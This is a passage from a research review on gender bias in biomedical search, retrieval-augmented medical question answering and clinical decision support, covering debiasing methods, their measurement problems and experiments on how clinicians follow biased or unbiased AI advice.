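| Text | Drug | Dose | Gender (positive is male) |
|---|---|---|---|
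| Question about a drug's dose | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Abstract about men | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Same abstract, reworded to be about women | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The abstract about men scores 0.56 + 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.94, and the one about women scores 0.56 + 0.36 − 0.02 = 0.90. The question does not mention gender, but its embedding leans slightly male, so the men's version ranks higher.

Many systems work in two stages, as *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) explains. A fast method first picks candidate documents. It may use embeddings or an older keyword formula such as BM25, which scores documents by the query words they contain. A slower model, the reranker, then reorders the candidates, often by processing the question and each document together.

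Some tools add further steps. The system in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) searches PubMed, the main public index of medical papers, by keyword and year. It reranks the results by meaning, discards those below a fixed relevance score and has a language model screen the remaining abstracts. Any of these steps could exclude a trial in women. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then writes an answer from the remaining documents.

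Gender can affect the result in four places:

- **The documents.** If few trials report results for women, there is little for the system to find.
- **The relevance labels.** Developers train rankers on examples that people have marked as relevant or irrelevant. If the markers treated trials in men as general evidence and trials in women as a special case, the ranker will learn to do the same.
- **The ranking.** The embeddings can favour one gender's version of a text, as in the example above.
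- **The answer.** A language model can leave out a finding about women even when the search has found it.

*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that language models can also favour male authors when choosing references. That may be unfair to female researchers, but it is a separate problem from missing evidence about female patients.

### Counting gendered words in the results

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, proposed an early measure of gender in rankings. They listed 32 female words, such as "she" and "woman", and 32 male ones. In the simpler version of their measure, a document counts as male if it contains any male word and as female if it contains any female word, so it can be both. For the top results of a search,

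rank bias = share with male words − share with female words

If four of the top ten results contain male words and three contain female words, the rank bias is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A positive number means the results lean male.

One study ran 1,765 queries that did not mention gender on a collection of 8.8 million web passages. Results from all the systems were biased toward male words. In the top ten results, the average rank bias was 0.039 for BM25, or about four more passages with male words than with female words per 100 results. It was 0.056 for the smaller of two BERT rerankers, or between five and six more per 100. Neural models showed more male bias than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons, but the differences were small.

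The queries were ordinary web searches, such as "what is a synonym for beautiful", chosen from those whose results leaned most strongly towards one gender. The figures therefore don't show how large the bias would be in a typical search, let alone a medical one.

A year later, Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, used a different measure and got the opposite ranking of the systems. They gave each passage a neutrality score:

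neutrality = 1 − |female share − ½| − |male share − ½|

The shares are fractions of the gendered words in the passage. A passage with six female words and four male ones scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. A passage with fewer than two gendered words scores 1, and any other passage that mentions only one gender scores 0. The score for a whole list gives more weight to the top positions and is divided by the best score possible for any ordering of the 200 candidates.

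The researchers tested 215 queries for which they judged that biased results would be socially harmful. Some were about health, including one on working out a normal body mass index. This time the neural models did better than BM25. A small BERT reranker, for example, scored 0.854, compared with 0.786 for BM25. Only an extended version of keyword search did worse than BM25, at 0.782. A hospital that wanted the less biased search engine would therefore make opposite choices depending on which paper it followed. The researchers attribute the lower scores of the two keyword methods to their less accurate results. But the two studies also used different queries, word lists and versions of BERT, so it is hard to say which difference caused the reversal.

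### Making rankings neutral

Rekabsaz and colleagues then debiased the BERT reranker with adversarial training, the approach Zhang and colleagues used on hospital notes. The discriminator was trained to distinguish gendered text from neutral text, rather than male from female. If the training fully succeeded, the reranker would have no information about whether a passage concerned women or people in general.

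They trained many versions and compared them on neutrality and on recall, here the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top ten.

| Ranking | Neutrality score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.786 | 0.230 |
| BERT reranker | 0.854 | 0.406 |
| Debiased, chosen for both neutrality and usefulness | 0.900 | 0.434 |
| Debiased, chosen for neutrality alone | 0.931 | 0.360 |
| The 200 candidates in random order | 0.948 | Not reported |

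The third row is a good result, since neutrality improved with no significant loss of usefulness. But the last row shows a serious weakness in the measure. Randomly shuffling the 200 candidates would produce a more neutral list than any of the rankers, even the debiased ones, and that list would be nearly useless to someone looking for an answer.

Sundararaman and Subramanian (2022), in *Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models*, used a simpler method. They worked with a public dataset that contains male, female and neutral versions of each document, and added a penalty to the training of a BERT model:

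penalty = α × (score of one document − score of another)²

The two documents are about different genders, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a document about men scores 3 and one about women scores 1, the penalty is 4α, and training can reduce it by bringing the scores closer together.

Before debiasing, the share of cases in which the male version scored highest differed from the female share by 11 percentage points on average. Afterwards, the difference was 5.7 points, and retrieval performance was generally 2% to 5% lower. A much stronger penalty brought the difference close to zero but severely damaged retrieval. The researchers paired documents at random, which may explain the damage. A pair could consist of a relevant document about men and an irrelevant one about women, and forcing their scores together removes the score gap that a search engine needs to rank the relevant one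 higher.

The results also varied. When the researchers trained the model on documents about intelligence, its average accuracy on other subjects fell from 66% to 59% (guessing would give 50%), and its preference switched from male to female.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026), Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff present evidence that helps explain this trade-off. They examined five search models using 118 queries and documents that differed only in gendered words. They ran a model on two versions of a document, copied the internal numbers from one part of the model in one run into the same part in the other, and measured how much the relevance score changed. If copying them closes most of the gap between the two scores, that part carries the gender signal.

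The signal was already present in the input embeddings of the gendered words. It then passed through a few attention heads (the parts of a language model that combine information from different words), mostly in the last layers. In one model, the signal was spread more widely.

The same heads also helped match words in the query to words in the document. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document that said "partner" had an advantage over versions with a gendered word, partly because it repeated a word from the query. Switching off the heads did not remove the largest advantages of this kind.

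This overlap could be a serious problem in medicine. If a doctor searches for "zolpidem dose in women", the word "women" in an abstract is both a gender signal and a match with the query. A method that suppresses the signal could lower the ranking of the papers the doctor is looking for.

Chen and colleagues also tried adjusting the models' internal values while the models ran. Changing the word embeddings in either direction shrank the gap between male and female versions, which may mean that the change only added noise. Changing the attention heads moved the preference towards women or men as intended. The researchers warn that this could also disrupt word matching, and they do not settle which preference would be right.

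### Finding the right dose for a woman

Chen and colleagues point out that some searches, such as those on pregnancy or ovarian cancer, should favour documents about women. These searches are easy to recognise. A question about a drug's dose is harder to recognise, because it may not mention sex even though the answer depends on it.

Suppose Ruth can't sleep while recovering in hospital, and her doctor asks a search tool what dose of zolpidem to prescribe. The tool returns ten papers. Two are trials in women whose abstracts contain "women" but no male words. The other eight refer only to "patients" or "adults". The two trials are the only papers in the collection that report results for women, so the recall of sex-specific evidence is 2/2, or 100%.

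These two papers matter because zolpidem takes longer to leave women's bodies. But their abstracts each score 0 for neutrality, while the other eight score 1, so the average is 0.8, ignoring position in the list. A system that favours neutral text can raise the average by replacing the two trials with two more papers about "adults". It could also balance the list by keeping the trials in women and replacing two general papers with trials in men.

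| List | Papers on women | Papers on men | General papers | Rank bias | Average neutrality | Recall of evidence on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 100% |

The neutral list gets perfect scores on both gender measures, but it gives Ruth's doctor no evidence about women. The balanced list gets the same rank bias score but the worst neutrality score.

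The measures would not penalise every useful paper, since a trial that compared the sexes and mentioned women and men equally often would score 1 for neutrality. Rekabsaz and colleagues also designed the score for questions on which gender should make no difference, where it makes more sense. If someone asks how important a governor is, calling the governor "he" adds nothing useful to a passage. The danger is in applying the same target to medicine. The question about zolpidem contains no gendered words, so it would count as a non-gendered query in a dataset like theirs.

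### When a model writes the answer

Three studies have looked at demographic bias in medical retrieval-augmented generation, and none provides good evidence that debiasing the search helps women.

In *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025) added a patient's race or gender to questions from four medical datasets. A search system then retrieved 15 snippets for each version from sources such as PubMed, textbooks and Wikipedia, and one of four language models wrote the answer. Without any debiasing, the documents retrieved for different versions of a question overlapped by 61% to 76%, depending on the model and dataset. So mentioning a patient's race or gender can change which evidence the model receives.

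A search system can be fair even if it returns different papers for men and women. For a question about zolpidem, a good system should find different papers for a woman. In one comparison, an embedding-based search had less overlap between groups' results than BM25 (63.9% against 70.8%), but its largest accuracy gap between groups was smaller (7 percentage points against 11).

The most effective debiasing method was a majority vote, in which the system answers the same question for patients of different races and genders, then gives everyone the most common answer. With the smaller DeepSeek model, this reduced the largest gap between groups from 13 points to 7 on one set of exam questions. Accuracy rose from 18.7% to 22.9%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers. A narrower gap means little when the model does worse than chance overall. The published gaps also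 cover race and gender together, so they don't show whether the difference between women and men changed.

Voting could also give women the wrong dose. With four racial groups and three genders, there are 12 versions of each question, and only four describe a woman. If the model correctly recommends a lower dose in those four and the standard dose in the other eight, the vote selects the standard dose. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that voting may hide clinically relevant differences.

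In one reported search, the question was about preventing chest pain in a Hispanic woman, but the system retrieved a document about male smokers with chronic lung disease, and the model chose a lung drug. Without the result for a man with the same symptoms, it is unclear whether the woman's gender contributed to the mistake.

*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found no gender gap for debiasing to correct. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini 300 pairs of exam questions in which only the patient's gender differed and the correct answer stayed the same. Without retrieved documents, the model answered 69% to 71% correctly. With documents from medical textbooks or a clinical reference collection, its accuracy rose to the low or mid 70s, with no new disparity between the sexes. This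 was true whether the documents were retrieved with BM25, a keyword search method, or MedCPT, a search model adapted to biomedical papers.

This is reassuring, but with 300 questions for each gender, a gap smaller than about 7 points would not reach significance in the kind of test the study used. Like most gender-swap tests, the study also left out questions whose answer depends on the patient's sex.

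The third study, *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to make the search itself fairer, but it searched patients' records rather than research papers. It used 4,485 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. For each patient, BM25 found similar past patients, and a small Llama model used the procedures those patients had undergone to identify the current patient's main procedure from four options.

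The researchers measured how closely the retrieved records matched the overall mix of patients, 43% of whom were female. A score of 0 means a perfect match. To improve the score, they added randomness so that the system sometimes picked less similar patients. They repeated the random selection 100 times for each setting. The table shows the results with five records per patient.

| Method | Gender exposure score (lower is fairer) | Accuracy |
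|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Not applicable | 0.80 |
| Always the five most similar patients | 0.324 | 0.92 |
| Some randomness | 0.199 | 0.89 for women, 0.87 for men |
| More randomness | 0.175 | 0.80 for women, 0.78 for men |

Before the change, accuracy was only about 0.01 higher for women than for men, so there was almost no gap to close. The randomness made the mix of records fairer but the answers less accurate for both sexes. At the strongest setting, the system was no more accurate for women than the model had been overall without retrieval. The middle setting reduced accuracy less, and Lunardi and colleagues found better compromises between fairness and accuracy when they retrieved more records.

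The exposure score has the same basic problem as the neutrality score. If a woman's search returned only other women because they had the most similar illnesses, the score would count this as unfair.

### Searching for sex differences on purpose

The opposite strategy is to include sex explicitly in the search. *Development of a PubMed Based Search Tool* (Song, Simonsen and colleagues, 2015) provides a set of search terms that doctors and researchers can paste into PubMed and combine with any disease. The search requires "sex" or "gender" in a paper's title, plus at least one term such as "sex factors" or "gender difference" in its record. At the time, PubMed's official subject headings had no term for "sex differences".

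The researchers tested the tool on 94 papers about sex differences in stroke and 95 about sex differences in diabetes, which they had gathered from PubMed searches, review articles and textbooks. They compared the tool with a simple search for the disease plus "sex difference", and with an expanded version that also accepted "women" or "female" in the title.

| Search | Stroke papers found (of 94) | Results per stroke paper found | Diabetes papers found (of 95) | Results per diabetes paper found |
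|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple keywords | 33 | 9.1 | 23 | 23.4 |
| Basic tool | 50 | 11.3 | 62 | 16.6 |
| Expanded tool | 77 | 21.1 | 81 | 68.8 |

For diabetes, the basic tool found nearly three times as many of the papers on the researchers' list as the simple search, and users had fewer results to read for each one. The expanded tool found 85% of the listed papers, but users had to read about 69 results for each one. Some of the extra results were about subjects such as violence against women. The results-per-paper figures probably overstate the reading needed, because useful papers that were not on the list counted as irrelevant.

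This is much better evidence that a tool helps people find sex-specific research than there is for any debiased ranker, although it covers only two diseases. The test also checks whether the search finds papers that report differences between women and men, which is the right thing to measure. But a busy doctor may not think to use the tool, and it misses papers that report women's results without mentioning sex or gender in the title. The test also excluded studies of only one sex, so the two trials in Ruth's example would not have counted.

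A neural search system could in principle do something similar automatically. When a question is about a dose, it could run a second search for sex differences and show those papers separately. The second search would use the gender information that debiasing methods try to remove.

### Trials that were never run

A search engine can only return papers that exist, however it ranks them. If only three of 40 trials of a drug report results for women separately, the best possible search would find those three. If none do, a doctor would have no direct evidence on the right dose for a woman, even with a perfect search engine.

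Rekabsaz and colleagues give an extreme example of how the document collection limits a ranking model. If every document about nurses describes a woman, every search about nurses will return documents about women, whichever model ranks them. The medical literature has similar gaps because many trials enrolled few women.

Search can help when the evidence exists but is hard to find. A trial's abstract may give only the overall result, while a table in the full paper gives separate results for women and men. A system that searches full papers could find that table. A search tool could also tell the doctor when none of the papers it found reported results for women. But a ranking that favours neutral wording might make the lack of results for women harder to notice, since the "adults" in an abstract may have been mostly men.

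### No test with clinicians

No published study appears to have tested a debiased biomedical search system with clinicians. The debiased rankers handled general web searches, and the medical studies compared models' answers with exam keys, reference texts or hospital records. So there is no direct evidence that debiasing helps doctors find better information about women. The results on neutrality give some reason to fear that it could hide such information.

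Two evaluations have tested AI search tools with real questions, but neither compared a tool before and after debiasing. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, ran a blinded evaluation with 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence. JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, describes a smaller evaluation with 100 questions, in which three physicians rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. A before-and-after comparison could use questions like these if the physicians also checked whether each answer included the available evidence on women.

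## Whether clinicians' decisions follow the model

A suggested diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it. Premise 4 also requires clinicians to decide differently with a debiased model than with the biased version or with no model. No published experiment appears to have tested this for women and men. Some researchers have changed the patient while keeping the advice the same, and others have changed the advice without comparing women and men.

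### Clinicians' bias without any software

*The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021) tested whether contact with colleagues makes clinicians less biased. The researchers recruited 840 American clinicians through a phone app and showed each a film of a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. Both actors looked about 65, wore the same clothes and followed the same script, and both films came with the same abnormal heart tracing.

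The clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days and chose one of four plans:

- **A:** low-dose aspirin and a return visit in a week, which was unsafe
- **B:** low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days
- **C:** full-dose aspirin and immediate referral to an emergency department, as guidelines recommend
- **D:** full-dose aspirin and an urgent invasive heart procedure, which was too much at this stage

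At first, 22% of the clinicians chose plan C for the white man and 14% for the Black woman. Their risk estimates were about equally accurate for the two patients, so they seem to have acted differently on similar judgments of the danger.

Two-thirds of the clinicians then joined anonymous networks of 40 people who had all seen the same patient. Twice, each clinician saw the average risk estimate of four others and could revise both answers. The rest watched the film again on their own. In the networks, the share choosing plan C for the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, while the share for the white man did not change significantly. The difference between the two patients was no longer significant. Among clinicians working alone, the share rose by 3 percentage points for the woman and 1 for the man, and the gap remained.

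Nobody had told the networked clinicians to be fair. Those with accurate estimates tended to keep them, while those with poor estimates moved further, which brought each group closer to the right answer. The exercise took about eight minutes. The incentive was strong, since only clinicians whose final plan was correct received the $30 payment. Still, the result makes it more plausible that software could also reduce bias in care, because it shows that a number from an outside source can change a biased treatment decision.

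### GPT-4's advice about the same patient

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the films to test advice from GPT-4. They recruited 50 physicians through Stanford University email lists and randomly assigned 25 to each film, without telling them that the patient's identity was of interest.

The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they received help from GPT-4 and could change that answer. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same prepared response. For the other two, they could ask GPT-4 anything.

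| | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| Correct after advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Average gain, out of four questions | 0.72 | 0.70 | |

Physicians changed their answers even on the hardest question, where only 12% had initially chosen the emergency department. Much of the improvement came from that question. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without GPT-4, but clinicians who rewatched the film alone in the earlier study barely improved, so reconsidering probably explains little of the gain.

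The trial provides much less evidence about bias. It could not show GPT-4 reducing a disadvantage for the Black woman, because she had none in this sample. Physicians improved equally with both patients, so the gap between them barely changed. They did better with the Black woman, the opposite of what Centola and colleagues had found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that this kind of bias does not appear consistently.

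Equal gains can also result from unequal use of the advice. Before the advice, physicians who saw the man got an average of 2.1 out of four answers wrong, compared with 1.5 for those who saw the woman. Their net gain was therefore about a third of their errors, compared with nearly half for those who saw the woman. If both groups had corrected the same share of their errors, the gap would have narrowed.

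Race and gender varied together in both experiments, so neither can separate their effects. Doing so would also require films of a white woman and a Black man. Goh and colleagues used one case and 25 physicians per film, so they also could not exclude a modest difference in how much the advice helped. Assuming individual gains had a standard deviation of 0.7 of a question, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 of a question, or 10 percentage points, which is larger than the 8-point gap in the first experiment.

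*Generative AI Can Help Doctors Diagnose Patients*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, quotes Centola, who worked on both studies, as concluding that "in this case" AI can improve decisions without introducing inequities. The qualification matters because GPT-4's suggestions were much the same whatever race or gender the researchers gave it. The trial shows what happened when the advice treated both patients alike, but without a biased version for comparison, it can't show what debiasing would have changed. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that discusses the trial, calls AI's role in reducing doctors' bias "uncertain".

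### When the advice is biased

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared a biased model with an unbiased one. The researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

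One group of participants had no software. The others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Adam and colleagues trained the biased version on just 2,000 short sentences, and it then suggested the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of these participants saw a recommendation to call for police or medical help, while others saw only a flag when the model detected a risk of violence.

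The table gives clinicians' odds of calling the police for one group of men divided by their odds for the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. At a ratio of 1.54, clinicians who called the police for 30% of white men would call the police for about 40% of otherwise similar African-American men.

| Advice to clinicians | African-American compared with white | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned |
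|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant disparities. Clinicians were about as likely to follow a recommendation to call the police from the biased model as from the unbiased one, so they don't seem to have noticed the bias. It would have been hard to notice, because each clinician saw each call with only one identity. A doctor treating Ruth would have the same problem, because the doctor would see the advice for Ruth but not the advice the system would have given for a man with the same note.

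This is the best available evidence that correcting a model's bias can change clinicians' decisions. The difference between the biased and unbiased recommendations is very unlikely to be due to chance for race, but is less certain for religion. However, clinicians using the unbiased model were only about as even-handed as they had been without software. Debiasing prevented a harm that the model would have caused, and there was no existing disparity for it to reduce.

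The experiment is also only indirect evidence on the question about women, because all the callers were men and the decision was only partly medical. The summaries stated each man's race outright, which may have made participants more careful and hidden a bias that a name or a voice would have revealed.

A larger diagnostic experiment found that biased advice also makes clinicians less accurate. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The models analyzed chest X-rays, not text. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely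 in anyone aged 80 or over.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Replacing a biased model with the standard one would therefore raise accuracy by about 14 points, but about 11 of those would only undo the harm from the biased model.

The biases were deliberately severe, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. When Krieger and colleagues changed the patient's gender, most of the significant shifts in GPT-4o's heart diagnoses were small, and correcting them would presumably affect fewer decisions. The published results combine all patients, so they don't show whether women or men lost more. But in Malcom and Smith's article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, warns that clinicians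 could amplify existing bias by relying on a model that learned from women's missed diagnoses.

### Whether clinicians can catch the errors

Debiasing matters more because clinicians are unlikely to reject biased advice reliably. They tend to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and several obvious remedies for it have worked poorly.

Explaining a biased model's predictions did little to protect clinicians' accuracy. Half of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw a heatmap that marked the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. For a model biased by age, the map might highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when clinicians saw these maps, which was not significantly better than with no explanation. Many participants may not have known what to look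 for. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

Training did not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

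Physicians with the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14.0 points across all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the group with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

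Experience does more to protect clinicians from following wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which probably encouraged everyone to trust the later ones.

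Another option is to withhold predictions when the model's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition the patient has. That tradeoff would be bad for women with heart attacks, whose main problem is missed diagnoses.

The wording of advice also affects how clinicians use it. In the hotline experiment, a recommendation from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so, while a flag from the same model had no significant effect. But flagging seemed to make good advice less effective. A recommendation from the unbiased model multiplied the odds by 2.74, while its flag multiplied them by only 1.57.

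A newer experiment casts doubt on softer wording as a general remedy. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 intensive care physicians to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible choice.

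The advice was often poor, and always following the single recommendation would have led to the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Yet physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those told what to avoid. Neither rate differed significantly from the 47.1% that physicians achieved without advice.

The physicians adopted bad recommendations about as often as good ones. But when the advice was poor, many chose a similar plan instead, such as one with a little less fluid, and these adjusted plans were much better than plans further from the recommendation. Participants in the hotline experiment could not adjust the advice in this way, because they could choose only police or medical help. That may explain why firm recommendations did harm there and not in the sepsis cases.

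Ruth's doctor would also have some discretion. If the system suggested anxiety, he could accept that anxiety was likely and still order a troponin test.

### When results seem to confirm the bias

Clinicians see what happens to their patients, so they might learn to distrust a biased model. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using an invented disease and drug. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients and decided one by one whether to treat them. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly responsive to the drug and half as less responsive.

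The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The physicians learned each patient's result immediately, but they generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and they didn't notice that either.

One reason such an error can survive is that acting on it produces misleading results. Suppose a physician treats 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly responsive but only 12 of the 30 labelled less responsive (these numbers are invented):

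| Label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Recovered without treatment | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly responsive | 24 of 30 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 18 of 30 |
| Less responsive | 12 of 30 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 12 of 30 |

The first group appears to do much better, as the AI predicted, but only because more of its members received the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, and would find the same 70% in both.

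If a model wrongly marked women as less likely to benefit from a heart treatment, doctors could get the same false confirmation. Real feedback would also be slower and less complete than in the experiment. A doctor who sends a woman home with a reflux diagnosis may never learn that she had a heart attack.

### How much of a correction reaches the patient

Suppose clinicians adopt the model's answer in a fixed share of cases, *a*, and otherwise keep their own. The difference between men and women in correct decisions is then

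final gap = (1 − *a*) × clinicians' own gap + *a* × model's gap

In a hypothetical case, clinicians on their own detect 80% of heart attacks in men and 70% in women. A biased model detects 90% in men and 75% in women, and a debiased version detects 90% in both.

| Share of answers adopted from the model | Gap with the biased model | Gap with the debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 10 points |
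| Half | 12.5 points | 5 points |
| All | 15 points | 0 points |

A model's gender bias affects patients' care only when clinicians follow the model, and the same is true of any correction to that bias. If clinicians ignore the model, women are still subject to whatever bias the clinicians already had. A hospital that makes its staff more sceptical of a biased model can therefore also reduce the benefit of debiasing it.

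The formula assumes that clinicians adopt advice equally often for women and men. If they don't, even a fair model can widen the gap. Suppose they adopt the debiased model's answer in 70% of men's cases but only 30% of women's, perhaps because they find a heart attack less believable in a woman. They would then recognise 87% of heart attacks in men and 76% in women. Both figures are better than before, but the gap grows from 10 points to 11.

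A fair model does not guarantee fair decisions, even when its advice makes clinicians more accurate. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Without help, both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Advice from a model designed to be fair raised each group's accuracy by more than a third in relative terms, but it widened the gap between skin tones among the primary-care physicians.

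Clinicians can also influence the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a customised GPT-4 system with 70 physicians. Some saw its diagnoses before giving their own, and others entered their own first. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. In the second group, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they saw the AI's response.

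But the system's supposedly independent list often repeated what the physician had entered. In a sample of 58 cases, it included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. If Ruth's doctor typed "anxiety, reflux, muscle strain", even a debiased model might return those diagnoses and make him more confident in them. Showing the model's list first would avoid this, but might make the doctor more dependent on it.

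Clinicians may also follow a model less in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot. It also suggests that making the chatbot less biased would have changed few of their decisions.

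### The missing comparison

Research from 2026 has not combined the two kinds of experiment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026) tests models from several companies by varying patients' race and sex, but it includes no clinicians.

| Study | Patient characteristics varied | Biased and unbiased advice compared | Clinicians took part |
|---|---|---|---|
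| Centola and colleagues | Race and gender together | No, advice came from peers | Yes |
| Goh and colleagues | Race and gender together | No | Yes |
| Adam and colleagues | Race and religion, men only | Yes | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues | No comparison of women and men | Yes | Yes |
| *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* | Race and sex separately | No | No |

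A direct test would give clinicians matched female and male patients, with advice from the original model, advice from its debiased version, or no advice. Without the no-advice group, fairer decisions with the debiased version could mean only that debiasing had removed a problem the software introduced, as it did in the hotline experiment.

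## Whether patients benefit and the gap narrows

No published study appears to have given clinicians a debiased language model and then followed their patients. The closest evidence on premises 5 and 6 comes from trials of ordinary clinical language tools and from medical thresholds and formulas revised to be fairer.

### Fewer mistakes in the notes

AI Consult is one of the best-studied language tools. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic records. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma, see most of its patients. As they fill in a record, the tool sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a coloured signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

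*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not. That gap could easily be due to chance.

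The error figures should also be read with caution. The study was written by employees of Penda, the local county government and OpenAI, which supplies the model. The raters also judged care from the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better records. If it reminds a clinician to note that a feverish child has no stiff neck, the examination looks more careful to the rater, even if the clinician would have checked the neck anyway.

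In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied an earlier version of the tool, which clinicians had to switch on with a button. They had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes at least in part. The reviewers found no patient who had come to harm as a result. In 118 cases, the tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes.

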